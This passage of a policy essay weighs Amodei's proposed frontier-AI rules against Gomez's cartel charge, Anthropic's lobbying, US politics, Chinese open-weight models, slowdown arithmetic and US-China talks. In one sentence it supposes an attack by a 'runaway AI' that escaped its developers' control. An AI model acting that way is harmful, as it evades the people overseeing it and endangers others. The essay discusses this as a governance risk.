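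A law like the one Amodei proposes avoids most of this, because companies can each obey it without making a deal. They also don't need a deal to publicly copy each other's precautions, as OpenAI did with evaluators.

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, Mark Zuckerberg also told the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel. But he signed the White House accord two weeks after the dispute began.

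Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, which is the best answer to Gomez. The burden would fall on the leaders, and a smaller company could use their waiting periods to catch up. But once it caught up, it would have to follow rules that its largest competitors had helped write, and it would have fewer lawyers than they do. That is a good reason to give smaller developers and outsiders a say from the start, but a weaker reason to have no rules, which Gomez himself doesn't ask for.

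Anthropic's lobbying gives his suspicion some support. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says promoting his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock has suggested testing this by writing the strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

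### A government that doesn't want to slow down

The July statement was addressed to the American government, whose President has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the President answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

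Amodei replies that companies shouldn't wait for legislators to pass a law before setting voluntary standards. He thinks evaluators inside the companies would make those standards easier to trust. The government has also done a little more than its language suggests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. His Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027.

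Congress may become more willing to regulate AI in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Trump could veto it, and Democrats would then need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority required to override him. A strong federal law before 2029 is therefore possible but unlikely, unless another accident changes some minds. States can act sooner, so whether Congress blocks state laws matters as much as what it passes.

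### China and open-weight models

None of these steps binds a Chinese developer, and Chinese companies keep publishing strong open-weight models. An American law could restrict who uses these models in the United States, but no agreement can recall them once they are published.

Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months, which limits how much time a slowdown can gain. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and slow to half their usual speed, while Chinese developers keep their pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 18 months. In that time the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress, so safety researchers have gained nine extra months. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains the same nine months. On these assumptions, slowing down alone can gain at most six to 12 months before China catches up, but Amodei hopes for one or two years.

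Amodei would make up the difference partly by keeping advanced chips from China and by preventing Chinese companies from stealing or distilling American models. Followers would also slow down somewhat if the leaders gave them less to copy. If the Chinese developers lost half as much speed as the Americans, the possible gain would double to between one and two years. But the restrictions on China also make an understanding with it harder. The state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to curb China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

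The two governments are nevertheless talking. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls an AI dialogue. The governments planned to talk again by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the reporting channel. It could help one side recognise that an attack by a runaway AI was an accident, but it doesn't slow anybody's research.

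The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a hotline, in June 1963. Less than two months later they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, most of which each country could detect from its own territory. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A training run is more like an underground test, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. A limit on Chinese and American models would therefore need inspectors, or monitoring devices on the chips, that both governments trusted.
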